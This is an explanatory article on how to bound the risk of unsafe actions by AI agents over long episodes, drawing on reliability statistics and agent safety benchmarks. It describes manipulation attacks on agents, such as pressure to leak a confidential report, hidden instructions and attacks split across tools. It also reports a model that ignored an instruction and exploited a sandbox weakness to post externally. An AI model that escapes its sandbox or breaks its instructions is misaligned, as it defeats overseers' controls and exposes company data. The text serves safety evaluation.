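Three hundred episodes of 50 steps contain 15,000 steps, so applying the rule to steps instead of episodes gives a limit of 3/15,000, or 0.02% per step. Dividing the 1% by 50 gives the same answer. This limit is fine as an average over the first 50 steps. But people usually want a per-step figure so that they can apply it to episodes of a different length, which requires two more assumptions.

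The 1% limit doesn't imply that the hazard is constant. The hazard could be zero for 49 steps and 1% at step 50, and the limit doesn't restrict the hazard at step 51.

The other assumption is that every step counts as independent evidence. Three episodes of 5,000 steps also contain 15,000 steps. Suppose that in 30% of episodes the agent misunderstands its permissions at the start and soon does something unsafe, and that the other 70% carry no risk. The three episodes then provide only three independent observations, however long they are, and there is a 34% chance that all three would be safe. An analyst who then claimed a limit of 0.02% per step would put the risk of a 50-step episode at no more than 1%, when it is about 30%.

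### Two tests with 15,000 safe steps each

Suppose a company wants to run the agent for 5,000 steps at a time. One developer has tested it in 300 episodes of 50 steps and another in three episodes of 5,000 steps, and neither saw an unsafe action.

With a constant hazard and independent steps, the first developer can use the formula for the risk per episode. A limit of 0.02% per step becomes 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, for a 5,000-step episode. The second developer has three safe observations of exactly the kind of episode that the company wants to run, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), which is also 63%. (With so few observations, the approximation 3/n is useless, because it gives 100%.)

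The two limits agree because a 5,000-step episode is a third of 15,000 steps in both calculations. But the second developer doesn't need either assumption about steps. Because each episode counts as one observation, the hazard within it can rise, fall or depend on earlier steps. The developer must still assume that the three episodes are independent and typical of the company's work.

A rising hazard is the main danger for the first developer. If tasks differ in how risky they are but the hazard is constant within each, 63% is still a valid upper limit. The riskier episodes drop out early, so the true risk over 5,000 steps is lower than the formula implies. If the hazard rises after step 50, the true risk could be anything up to 100%.

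The two tests are also good at finding different problems. The table below gives each test's chance of revealing at least one unsafe action for each of three imaginary agents.

| Hazard | True risk over 5,000 steps | Found by 300 episodes of 50 steps | Found by 3 episodes of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% at every step | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% at step 1, then zero | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| Zero for 50 steps, then 0.1% | 99% | 0% | practically 100% |

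The two tests have equal exposure, but they give equal evidence only for the first agent. The short test covers many tasks and would probably catch an agent that sometimes misreads its instructions, but it can't catch one that loses track of a rule at step 200. The long test would almost certainly catch a common late failure, but it would miss most problems that affect only a few tasks because it has only three tasks.

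Neither test comes close to showing that long episodes are safe. Without assumptions about steps, a developer would need about 300 safe 5,000-step episodes to bring the upper limit on the risk per episode down to 1%. That is 1.5 million steps, a hundred times as many as in either test.

### How much testing rare failures need

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see one failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per ten-hour mission. It would take about 1.14 million years on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

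The second figure replaces longer running time with more copies, as the test with 300 short episodes does, and it's correct only if the failure rate is constant. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a changing rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it from there. For an agent, that would mean starting from states saved thousands of steps into an episode, and creating those states would require running long episodes first.

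According to Butler and Finelli, testers could rarely afford more than ten flight computers. Copies of an agent are much cheaper, so developers can realistically check for a risk of one in 1,000 per episode. Checking for a risk of one in a billion would still take three billion safe episodes.

The risk can also be estimated by testing the safeguards separately. If an agent attempts something unsafe in one episode in 1,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the combined risk is one in a million, but only if the monitor catches this agent's real attempts as reliably as it caught the ones in its own test. Butler and Finelli warn against a similar assumption, that redundant programs voting on each output fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If their failures were independent, two of them would fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.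 If the real rate of joint failure were 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 300 times as high, a year of testing would still probably not show one. In an experiment they cite, with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a test without failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who initially considers every rate equally likely. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time t is

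t₀/(t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An agent with 15,000 safe steps has a 75% chance of getting through another 5,000 safely, so the expected risk is 25%. This is well below the 63% limit because it averages over the possible hazards, whereas the limit is based on a hazard close to the highest that the data allow.

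An observer can start with more confidence than that, but can reach a very strong conclusion from a short test only if they mostly believed it already. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the software has a 50% chance of running for another million without failing. Under one suitable prior, that person must already have put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 46%.

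In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test software and its checks for failure could be trusted. Agent tests raise the same doubt when a language model decides which actions were unsafe.

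Their 1993 paper also suggests designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, nobody could assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. For an agent, backups and narrow permissions could serve the same purpose.

### What prior evidence can add

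Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to take account of that knowledge. The assessor only has to say something like "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target", rather than how likely every possible rate is. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

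In their example, an assessor wants to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more fatal events per mile than human drivers. Under the rule of three, this takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

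For agents, let p be the risk per episode that the developer wants to rule out, ε a much lower target, and θ the prior confidence that the agent meets the target. After n safe episodes, the confidence that the risk is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a good agent only just meets the target ε and a bad one is only just above the limit p. If p is 1% and ε is 0.01%, a developer with 90% prior confidence needs about 75 safe episodes to reach 95% confidence, compared with about 300 under the rule of three. A developer with 10% prior confidence needs about 520.

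The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. An agent's sandbox might qualify, since people can check its permissions without predicting what the model will do. A good record with earlier models is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula by which an observer who starts in ignorance and sees a method succeed in all n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need eight successful models in a row to claim 90% for the ninth, and the ninth would have to be similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of such similarity for software.

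Evidence from testing one version of an agent may not carry over to the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that any testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing a new version of a car would need if an assessor relaxed this requirement, given that the first version had driven the necessary 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor has lost a strong prior belief about the target and gained only a weaker one about how the two versions compare.

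All these figures depend on the assumption that the miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. They find that if the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that successes tend to follow successes, and doesn't think the software could be free of faults, a long enough run of successes lowers the assessor's confidence in it.

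If runs are perfectly correlated, every run repeats the result of the first, and a million successes are no more surprising than one. Independent runs of even a very reliable program would eventually include a failure, so a longer clean record is stronger evidence of perfect correlation, in which case it shows little about the failure rate. In practice, this may happen because the test cases were all easy or the checks missed failures. An isolated failure can even restore some confidence, because it shows that failures can occur and be noticed.

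If the software might be free of faults, confidence has an upper limit but doesn't fall. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% confident that there are no faults and sees a 10% chance that test results are positively correlated can never be more than 87.5% confident, however many tests succeed. The same reasoning applies to an agent's steps, because 5,000 safe steps in one episode may show only that the task was easy.

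Operators can also gather evidence during deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which operators deploy a self-driving car in stages and rely only on claims about a limited period ahead. A company could similarly raise an agent's step budget in stages. But each increase adds steps that nobody has yet observed, whereas a car's next thousand miles may be much like its last thousand.

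### A lower bound for each prompt

The rule of three gives one limit for all tasks together, though some are much riskier than others. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, by Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, instead gives each prompt its own lower bound on T, the number of responses drawn for that prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The method calculates these bounds so that, for at least 90% of new prompts, T is no smaller than the bound.

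A prediction model first estimates how many responses each prompt can produce before one is unsafe. Because these estimates may be wrong, a conformal stage then adjusts them, using prompts held back from training, so that the resulting bounds hold as often as claimed. A setting τ controls how cautious all the bounds are. For each value of τ, the method estimates the share of held-back prompts that produce an unsafe response before their bound, then picks the least cautious value that keeps this estimated share within 10%.

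Censoring complicates this, because drawing enough responses to check every bound would take too much compute. The researchers choose some prompts at random and draw responses only for those, up to a preset number. Each chosen prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. Suppose 1,000 held-back prompts each had that chance, and 20 of the chosen ones produce an unsafe response before their bound. The estimated share is 20 × 4/1,000, or 8%, so the setting is acceptable. With 30, the share would be 12%, and the bounds would be too high.

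The limit on responses can depend on the prompt but not on the responses themselves, because otherwise the censoring would be informative. Within the total budget, the researchers set the probability of choosing each prompt to make the estimate as stable as possible. With these probabilities, a prompt that needs four times as many responses is generally half as likely to be chosen.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however bad the predictions are and however the responses to one prompt depend on each other. It isn't quite 90%, though. With probability 1 − δ, the coverage (the share of new prompts for which the bound holds) is at least

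90% − √[(2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/n]

where n is the number of held-back prompts and γ is the largest weight. With 20,000 prompts, weights of up to 4 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 82.5%.

The measured coverage was closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues took 99,442 sentences from a toxic-language dataset, used the first half of each as a prompt, and drew about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. A classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The method's coverage stayed near 90% at every budget they tried, and its bounds became longer as the budget grew. Without the conformal stage, the bounds were too cautious on these data and missed the target in a simulation. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

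The 90% is an average over all prompts, so Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold. The guarantee also fails if users start sending different kinds of prompts, and it relies on the classifier's labels being correct.

### From prompts to trajectories

To use the method for agents, an analyst would replace the prompt with a task and the count of responses with the step of the first unsafe action. The guarantee already allows dependence between steps within each sequence, but several other parts of the method would have to change.

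An agent eventually finishes its task, whereas responses can be sampled from a model indefinitely. Completion is a competing event, so the analyst should set T to infinity for an episode that ends safely. Treating completion as censoring would break the guarantee, because when an agent finishes depends on what it did. A preset step budget satisfies the condition on censoring, but a token budget may not.

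Someone would also have to identify when the first unsafe action occurred in each trajectory, which is much harder than classifying one response. The method needs many tasks drawn from the agent's real work. With 300 tasks and no extra weighting, the correction in the formula is 26 percentage points, which reduces a 90% guarantee to about 64%. A 99.9% target would suit serious harm better, but with fewer than about 21 million tasks, the correction alone would exceed the permitted 0.1% failure rate.

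The method can't certify a bound longer than the largest budget used to check it. For example, if no test episode ran for more than 50 steps, it can't certify a bound of 5,000 steps.

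## How far do short tests misjudge the risk of long episodes?

Suppose a test finds an unsafe action in 1% of episodes that run for 20 steps, and a company then runs the agent for much longer. The risk of the longer episodes depends on the Weibull shape k:

| Shape k | Hazard over time | Risk by step 20 | Risk by step 40 | Risk by step 200 | Risk by step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 1% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 10% |
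| 0.7 | falling | 1% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 1 | constant | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1.5 | rising | 1% | 2.8% | 27% | nearly 100% |

If the company reports 1% as the risk of a 2,000-step episode, the figure is too low for every shape in the table, by a factor of 10 to 100. If it instead scales the 1% up assuming a constant hazard, it gets 63%, which is more than six times too high if k is 0.5 and too low if k is 1.5.

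For episodes only twice as long as the test, the shape hardly matters. It matters more the further the company extrapolates, because a Weibull curve that passes through the test result at step m gives a cumulative hazard at step n of

H(n) = H(m) × (n/m)ᵏ

When n is 100 times m, raising k by 0.15 doubles the cumulative hazard. When unsafe actions are rare, the standard error of k is roughly k/√d, where d is the number of unsafe actions in the test. Estimating a k of about 1 to within 0.15 (with 95% confidence) therefore takes about 170 unsafe actions, or about 17,000 episodes at a risk of 1% per episode. Even then, the prediction is right only if the same curve continues to step 2,000, which a 20-step test can't show.

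### Testing the extrapolation on BLINDSPOT

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do something unsafe when a conversation is limited to one, four or eight turns, or runs to its full length. A turn is one user message plus everything the agent does in response, which can include several tool calls.

A language model plays the user, usually an employee of a simulated company. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks the agent to summarise a confidential quarterly report. The analyst later asks the agent to send the report to an outside consultant, claiming that management has approved this. If the agent refuses, the simulated user tries a different justification. The benchmark has 35 scenarios, 22 kinds of attack and more than 2,500 trajectories, which average 14.7 turns. Some attacks hide instructions in documents or tool results instead of the user's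 messages.

The event is an unsafe completion, meaning the agent performs, enables or causes something the company's policy prohibits. Software checks which tool calls ran and what they changed, so an agent that only claims to have sent the report doesn't count as unsafe. Language models judge the cases these checks can't settle, and people review the doubtful ones.

Here are the results for seven of the 13 models, with two predictions of the full-length rate. The first assumes a constant hazard equal to the one-turn rate, and the second uses a Weibull curve through the one-turn and four-turn rates. Both treat a full episode as 14.7 turns.

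| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Constant-hazard prediction | Weibull prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 53% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 85% | 43% |
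| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 95% | 59% |

The one-turn failure rate is far below the long-episode rate for every model. Scaling it up with a constant hazard gives a prediction that is far too high for the 11 models that sometimes failed in one turn. For the two that never did, the prediction is zero, which is too low.

The Weibull curve does surprisingly well, predicting the rates for all 11 models to within about three percentage points, with values of k between 0.5 and 0.8. For Llama 3.3 70B, though, three points is nearly half of the true rate. The published rates are also rounded to whole percentages, which matters a lot when they are small. A one-turn rate of "1%" could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the constant-hazard prediction for GPT-5.6 Terra could be from 7% to 20%.

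A longer test makes the choice of curve less important. If the analyst starts from the eight-turn rates instead, even a constant hazard predicts the full-length rate to within about one percentage point for the five safest models. The prediction is still about seven points too high for GPT-4o and eleven too high for Mistral Large 3.

### Why the good fit may be misleading

These results are not enough to conclude that hazards fall during an episode, with a k of about 0.6. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no confidence intervals for these rates. The rates also combine 22 kinds of attack, and a mixture of easy and hard scenarios would flatten the curve even if the hazard were constant in each. Since 14.7 turns is an average, some of the apparent fall after turn 8 may come from episodes that had already ended.

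In a separate set of 16 unsafe trajectories, none turned unsafe in the first four turns. Three had turned unsafe by turn 5, eight by turn 11, thirteen by turn 13 and all 16 by turn 19. Yet the rates in the table suggest that half of GPT-4o's unsafe completions happen within four turns. If that were true of these trajectories, the chance of all 16 turning unsafe after turn 4 would be about one in 65,000. Even at the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the smallest share of early failures, the chance would be about 1%. The 16 are therefore very unlikely to be a random sample of episodes with the timing that the table implies.

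One possible explanation is that the simulated user's prompt includes the turn limit. In a typical attack, the simulated user starts with legitimate requests, builds up pressure and only then asks for something forbidden. It can wait until turn 10 to do so in a full-length conversation, but with a limit of one turn it may make the forbidden request immediately. The one-turn rate would then measure the risk of a very short attack rather than the hazard at the first turn of a long one. Another possibility is that the 16 trajectories were unusual, since the paper uses them to illustrate delayed failures.

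If the first explanation is right, the hazard within a full-length conversation could rise even though the rates in the table flatten out. The curve would still help predict what happens when someone raises the turn limit and attackers adjust to it, but it wouldn't show at which turn a supervisor should pay most attention.

### Persistent users and second attempts

Part of the added risk in longer conversations comes from the user adapting to the agent's replies. Asif and colleagues compared their usual simulated user with one that couldn't see those replies. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completion was 11% when the user couldn't see the replies and 22% when it could. Every model's rate was higher when the user could see them, by a factor of between 1.6 and 4. The fourfold increase was for Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate rose only from 1% to 4%. Most real users aren't trying to manipulate their agent,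 so neither the rates nor the shape of the curve should carry over to an agent that works alone on an ordinary task.

GPT-4o initially refused in 57% of the attacks, but it later complied in about a quarter of those. These episodes made up 15% of all attacks and roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's unsafe completions. A test that ended at the first refusal would have counted them all as safe.

After initially refusing, models gave in between 5% of the time (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 60% of the time (Mistral Large 3). But the figures for the strongest models can't all be right. The paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then gave in during 4% of attacks, yet did something unsafe in only 2% of attacks overall. The figures for the other two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.6 contradict each other in the same way.

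Results from repeated runs are another reason not to treat a long episode as a series of short ones. In a single run, GPT-4o did something unsafe in 23% of the combinations of scenario and attack. If all combinations were equally risky and repeated runs were independent, 93% of combinations would produce at least one unsafe run in ten. Only 51% did, so the risk is concentrated in some combinations. An agent that spends a long episode on one task may likewise face the same risks repeatedly, while one that works through ten different tasks faces new ones.

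### The same scenarios with four turns and with ten

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* compares short and long episodes more directly, using the same scenario, model and safety instructions at both lengths. Its main test allows at most four turns. In each turn, a simulated attacker pressures the agent, and the agent makes one tool call or gives a final answer. For 180 scenarios spread over five models, the researchers also ran an episode with a ten-turn limit. An episode counts as an event if a language-model judge labels it unsafe.

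| Scenarios | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns | Constant-hazard prediction for 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Long-horizon instability (35) | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift (35) | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| Other risks (110) | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

The largest rise was for long-horizon instability, where small errors build up over many steps and the agent skips the checks that would catch them. There was no rise for objective drift, where the agent gradually replaces the user's goal with a different one. This is surprising because drift ought to be sensitive to episode length, but with only 35 scenarios, a moderate rise could easily go undetected.

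The constant-hazard prediction is too high in every row. Some episodes stopped before the tenth turn because the agent had finished or the conversation had ended naturally. The comparison therefore shows how much risk a higher limit adds in practice, which is less than if every episode had run for ten turns.

The overall rise of 6.1 points is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points. The p-value and the totals imply that 17 scenarios were unsafe only with ten turns and six were unsafe only with four. A longer limit can't make an unsafe action disappear, so those six presumably reflect the randomness of separate runs or of the judge. The labels add uncertainty too, because individual human labels matched the judge's only 78% of the time in a check on 160 four-turn trajectories. Some of the judge's errors should cancel out,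 since it labelled both lengths, but it may be worse at judging longer trajectories.

The four-turn limit also affects how to interpret the benchmark's earlier finding that 54.7% of the analysed unsafe episodes turned unsafe within two turns, which is half of a four-turn episode. If the hazard were constant, at the benchmark's average unsafe rate of 47.1%, about 58% of unsafe episodes would turn unsafe in the first two turns, so the observed timing gives no reason to think the hazard was higher at the start.

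### How long do deployed agents run?

Most interactive work is fairly short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, which makes roughly 40 actions per session. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, and novices' to about five.

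Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, though this figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

These Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. Agents that run without a user, for instance in an automated pipeline, account for a substantial share of Claude Code's use, and their episodes could be much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks", but doesn't give the number of steps in such an episode.

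| Test or deployment | Typical or maximum length |
|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, main test | At most 4 tool calls |
| BLINDSPOT | 14.7 turns on average, with 4.5 to 23 tool calls depending on the attack |
| Claude Code, typical interactive session | About 4 turns and 40 actions |
| Claude Code, longest 0.1% of turns in January 2026 | Over 45 minutes for one turn |
| OpenAI's long-running models | Hours to weeks |

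The gap between BLINDSPOT and a typical coding session is therefore small, perhaps a factor of two to nine in tool calls, but it is much larger for an agent that works for days. At one action every ten seconds, such an agent takes 8,640 actions a day, nearly 400 times as many as the most tool-intensive attacks in BLINDSPOT. No plausible amount of short testing would determine k well enough to extrapolate that far.

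Very long episodes can account for much of the risk even when they are rare. If 99 of 100 episodes have 40 steps and one has 4,000, the long one contains about half of all the steps. With a constant hazard of 0.02% per step, it would account for about 40% of the expected unsafe episodes, and for more if the hazard rises as an episode goes on. Testing at the median length would miss this.

### What else changes when episodes get longer

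Even a perfect estimate of k would not be enough to predict the risk of long episodes if they differ from short ones in other ways. OpenAI found several such differences during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. It paused access because the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, and it followed those. A sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the submission. A test that stopped after 50 minutes would have recorded only blocked attempts.

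The new model may have been no more inclined than its predecessors to make an unauthorised submission. In competing-hazards terms, the chance of a safe stop had fallen. The earlier models had given up before they could do any harm, so results from a model that gives up easily are a poor guide to the risk from a more persistent one.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Asif and colleagues used shorter episodes to measure the effect of letting an agent's actions permanently change its environment. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completion was 22% when files, permissions and approvals carried over from turn to turn, and 15% in a text-only version. These changes accumulate as an episode gets longer, and an approval that was valid at step 10 may have expired by step 500.

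Longer work often requires more tools. In BLINDSPOT, attacks that split a forbidden task across several tools succeeded most often against every model. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 18% for attacks that exploited outdated approvals or other aspects of the system's state. Scenarios that involved more than one part of a business were also riskier than those confined to one, but the two groups had different mixes of attacks, so the additional systems may not be the cause.

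Supervision may make a deployed agent safer than the same agent in an unsupervised test, but this protection is probably weakest in long, complex episodes. Anthropic found that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks on its public API, but in only 67% for complex ones. It also found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it at least 750 times. However, experienced users interrupt it more often.

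An agent that has access to its step budget may behave differently from the start. If it does, the first 50 steps of a long episode aren't equivalent to a 50-step test, and a hazard curve fitted to the test won't describe them. A test can easily introduce this problem by accident. In BLINDSPOT, for example, the simulated user has access to the number of turns it will get.

### Running fewer but longer episodes

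The simplest remedy is to test episodes as long as those the company plans to run. OpenAI recommends that tests reflect the kinds and lengths of episodes that occur in deployment.

Extrapolating precisely from short tests takes at least as many steps as testing long episodes directly. Estimating k to within 0.15 takes 17,000 episodes of 20 steps, or 340,000 steps in total, which is enough for 170 episodes of 2,000 steps. If the true risk of a 2,000-step episode is 63%, those 170 episodes would measure it to within about seven percentage points. Extrapolating from the short episodes would leave a range of about 40% to 87%, even if the Weibull curve were exactly right.

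For the same total number of steps, long episodes usually cost more to run than short ones because the model has to process a longer history at later steps. Developers can run episodes in parallel, but a week-long episode still takes a week, and by then they may want to test a newer version. Also, 170 long episodes cover fewer kinds of task than 17,000 short ones.

Long episodes are also harder to check, because a person or an automated checker has to examine every step of, say, a 2,000-step trajectory. When Asif and colleagues judged trajectories only by the agent's final response, they missed 22% of the unsafe completions. Combining automatic checks of the tool calls with a language-model judge reduced this to 3%, measured against the benchmark's own final labels.

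The developer should also include every episode the agent starts, even though many end long before step 2,000. Keeping only the episodes that get that far would leave out every episode that ended because of an early unsafe action, and might select the tasks that the agent finds hardest or can't complete at all.

### Testing one scenario at several lengths

Long and short tests usually contain different tasks, so a difference in risk could come from the tasks instead of the length. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* avoided this by running the same scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. This pairing also reduced the standard error of the difference to about 2.6 points, from the about 5.2 points expected with 180 different scenarios at each length. An unpaired test would have needed about four times as many scenarios to be equally precise.

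A developer can compare short and long episodes in two ways. The first is to run each scenario once with a high step limit and count from the log how many episodes had turned unsafe by steps 20, 200 and 2,000. This takes no extra runs and shows how risk builds up within long episodes. The second is to run each scenario separately with limits of 20, 200 and 2,000 steps, which takes more runs but shows whether the limit itself affects the risk. If 1% of episodes turn unsafe by step 20 when the limit is 20, but only 0.2% do when it is 2,000, the agent or the simulated user is probably responding to the limit.

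Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of episodes. An easier precaution is to hide the limit from both the agent and the simulated user, but this could make the test less realistic if deployed agents can see how much budget they have left.

Raising the limit also doesn't lengthen a scenario that the agent finishes in 15 steps. The developer would have to extend the task itself, perhaps by giving the agent 50 files to process instead of five. But the added work may be repetitive and contain no new opportunities for harm, which would make long episodes look safer than they are. Basing the extensions on real logs should reduce this problem.

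### Starting from saved points

To study what happens after step 1,000, a developer could run some long episodes once, save the complete state of each at step 1,000 (the conversation, files, permissions and running programs), and start many tests from there instead of repeating the first 1,000 steps each time. Running 1,000 continuations of 100 steps takes 100,000 steps, while running 1,000 full episodes to step 1,100 would take up to 1.1 million.

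BLINDSPOT has a small version of this. It can return to a saved point just before a risky decision and, with the same history, try a different response, such as asking for approval or blocking the action. In their results, Asif and colleagues distinguish branches they ran from those whose outcomes they only estimated. OpenAI similarly replayed a few real internal tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were all of low severity.

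Those replays were a good way to test safeguards, but they couldn't show how often the model misbehaves, because OpenAI had chosen tasks where the model had already misbehaved. To estimate the hazard after step 1,000, the developer has to choose saved points at random from all the episodes that are still running and have been safe so far. The developer then has to combine that estimate with the risk of the first 1,000 steps to get the risk of a whole episode.

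Many continuations can also give false confidence if they come from only a few saved points. Suppose that in 5% of episodes the agent has forgotten a safety rule by step 1,000 and has a hazard of 2% per step from then on, while the other 95% carry no risk. The true risk over the next 100 steps is 4.3%. With ten saved points, there is a 60% chance that the agent still remembers the rule at every one. All 1,000 continuations would then be safe, and an analyst who treated them as independent would put the upper limit on the risk at 0.3%. Taking five continuations from each of 200 saved points would require the same number of continuation steps and almost certainly include some of the risky states. But the developer would first need to run 200 long episodes, which would remove much of the saving.

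Restoring the state is difficult. OpenAI cautions that its replays didn't always lead to the same misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because it couldn't reconstruct the environment perfectly. For example, a login may have expired or a website may have changed since the original run.

Saved points also go out of date when the model changes. If a developer uses an old model's trajectories to test a new one, the new model starts with a history it might never have produced. Mistakes in that history could make the new model look more dangerous than it is. If the old model was more careful, the new model would start from a tidier state than it would have reached itself, and could look safer than it is. The developer can check for this by running a few episodes with the new model from the beginning and comparing its hazard after step 1,000 with its hazard in the continuations.
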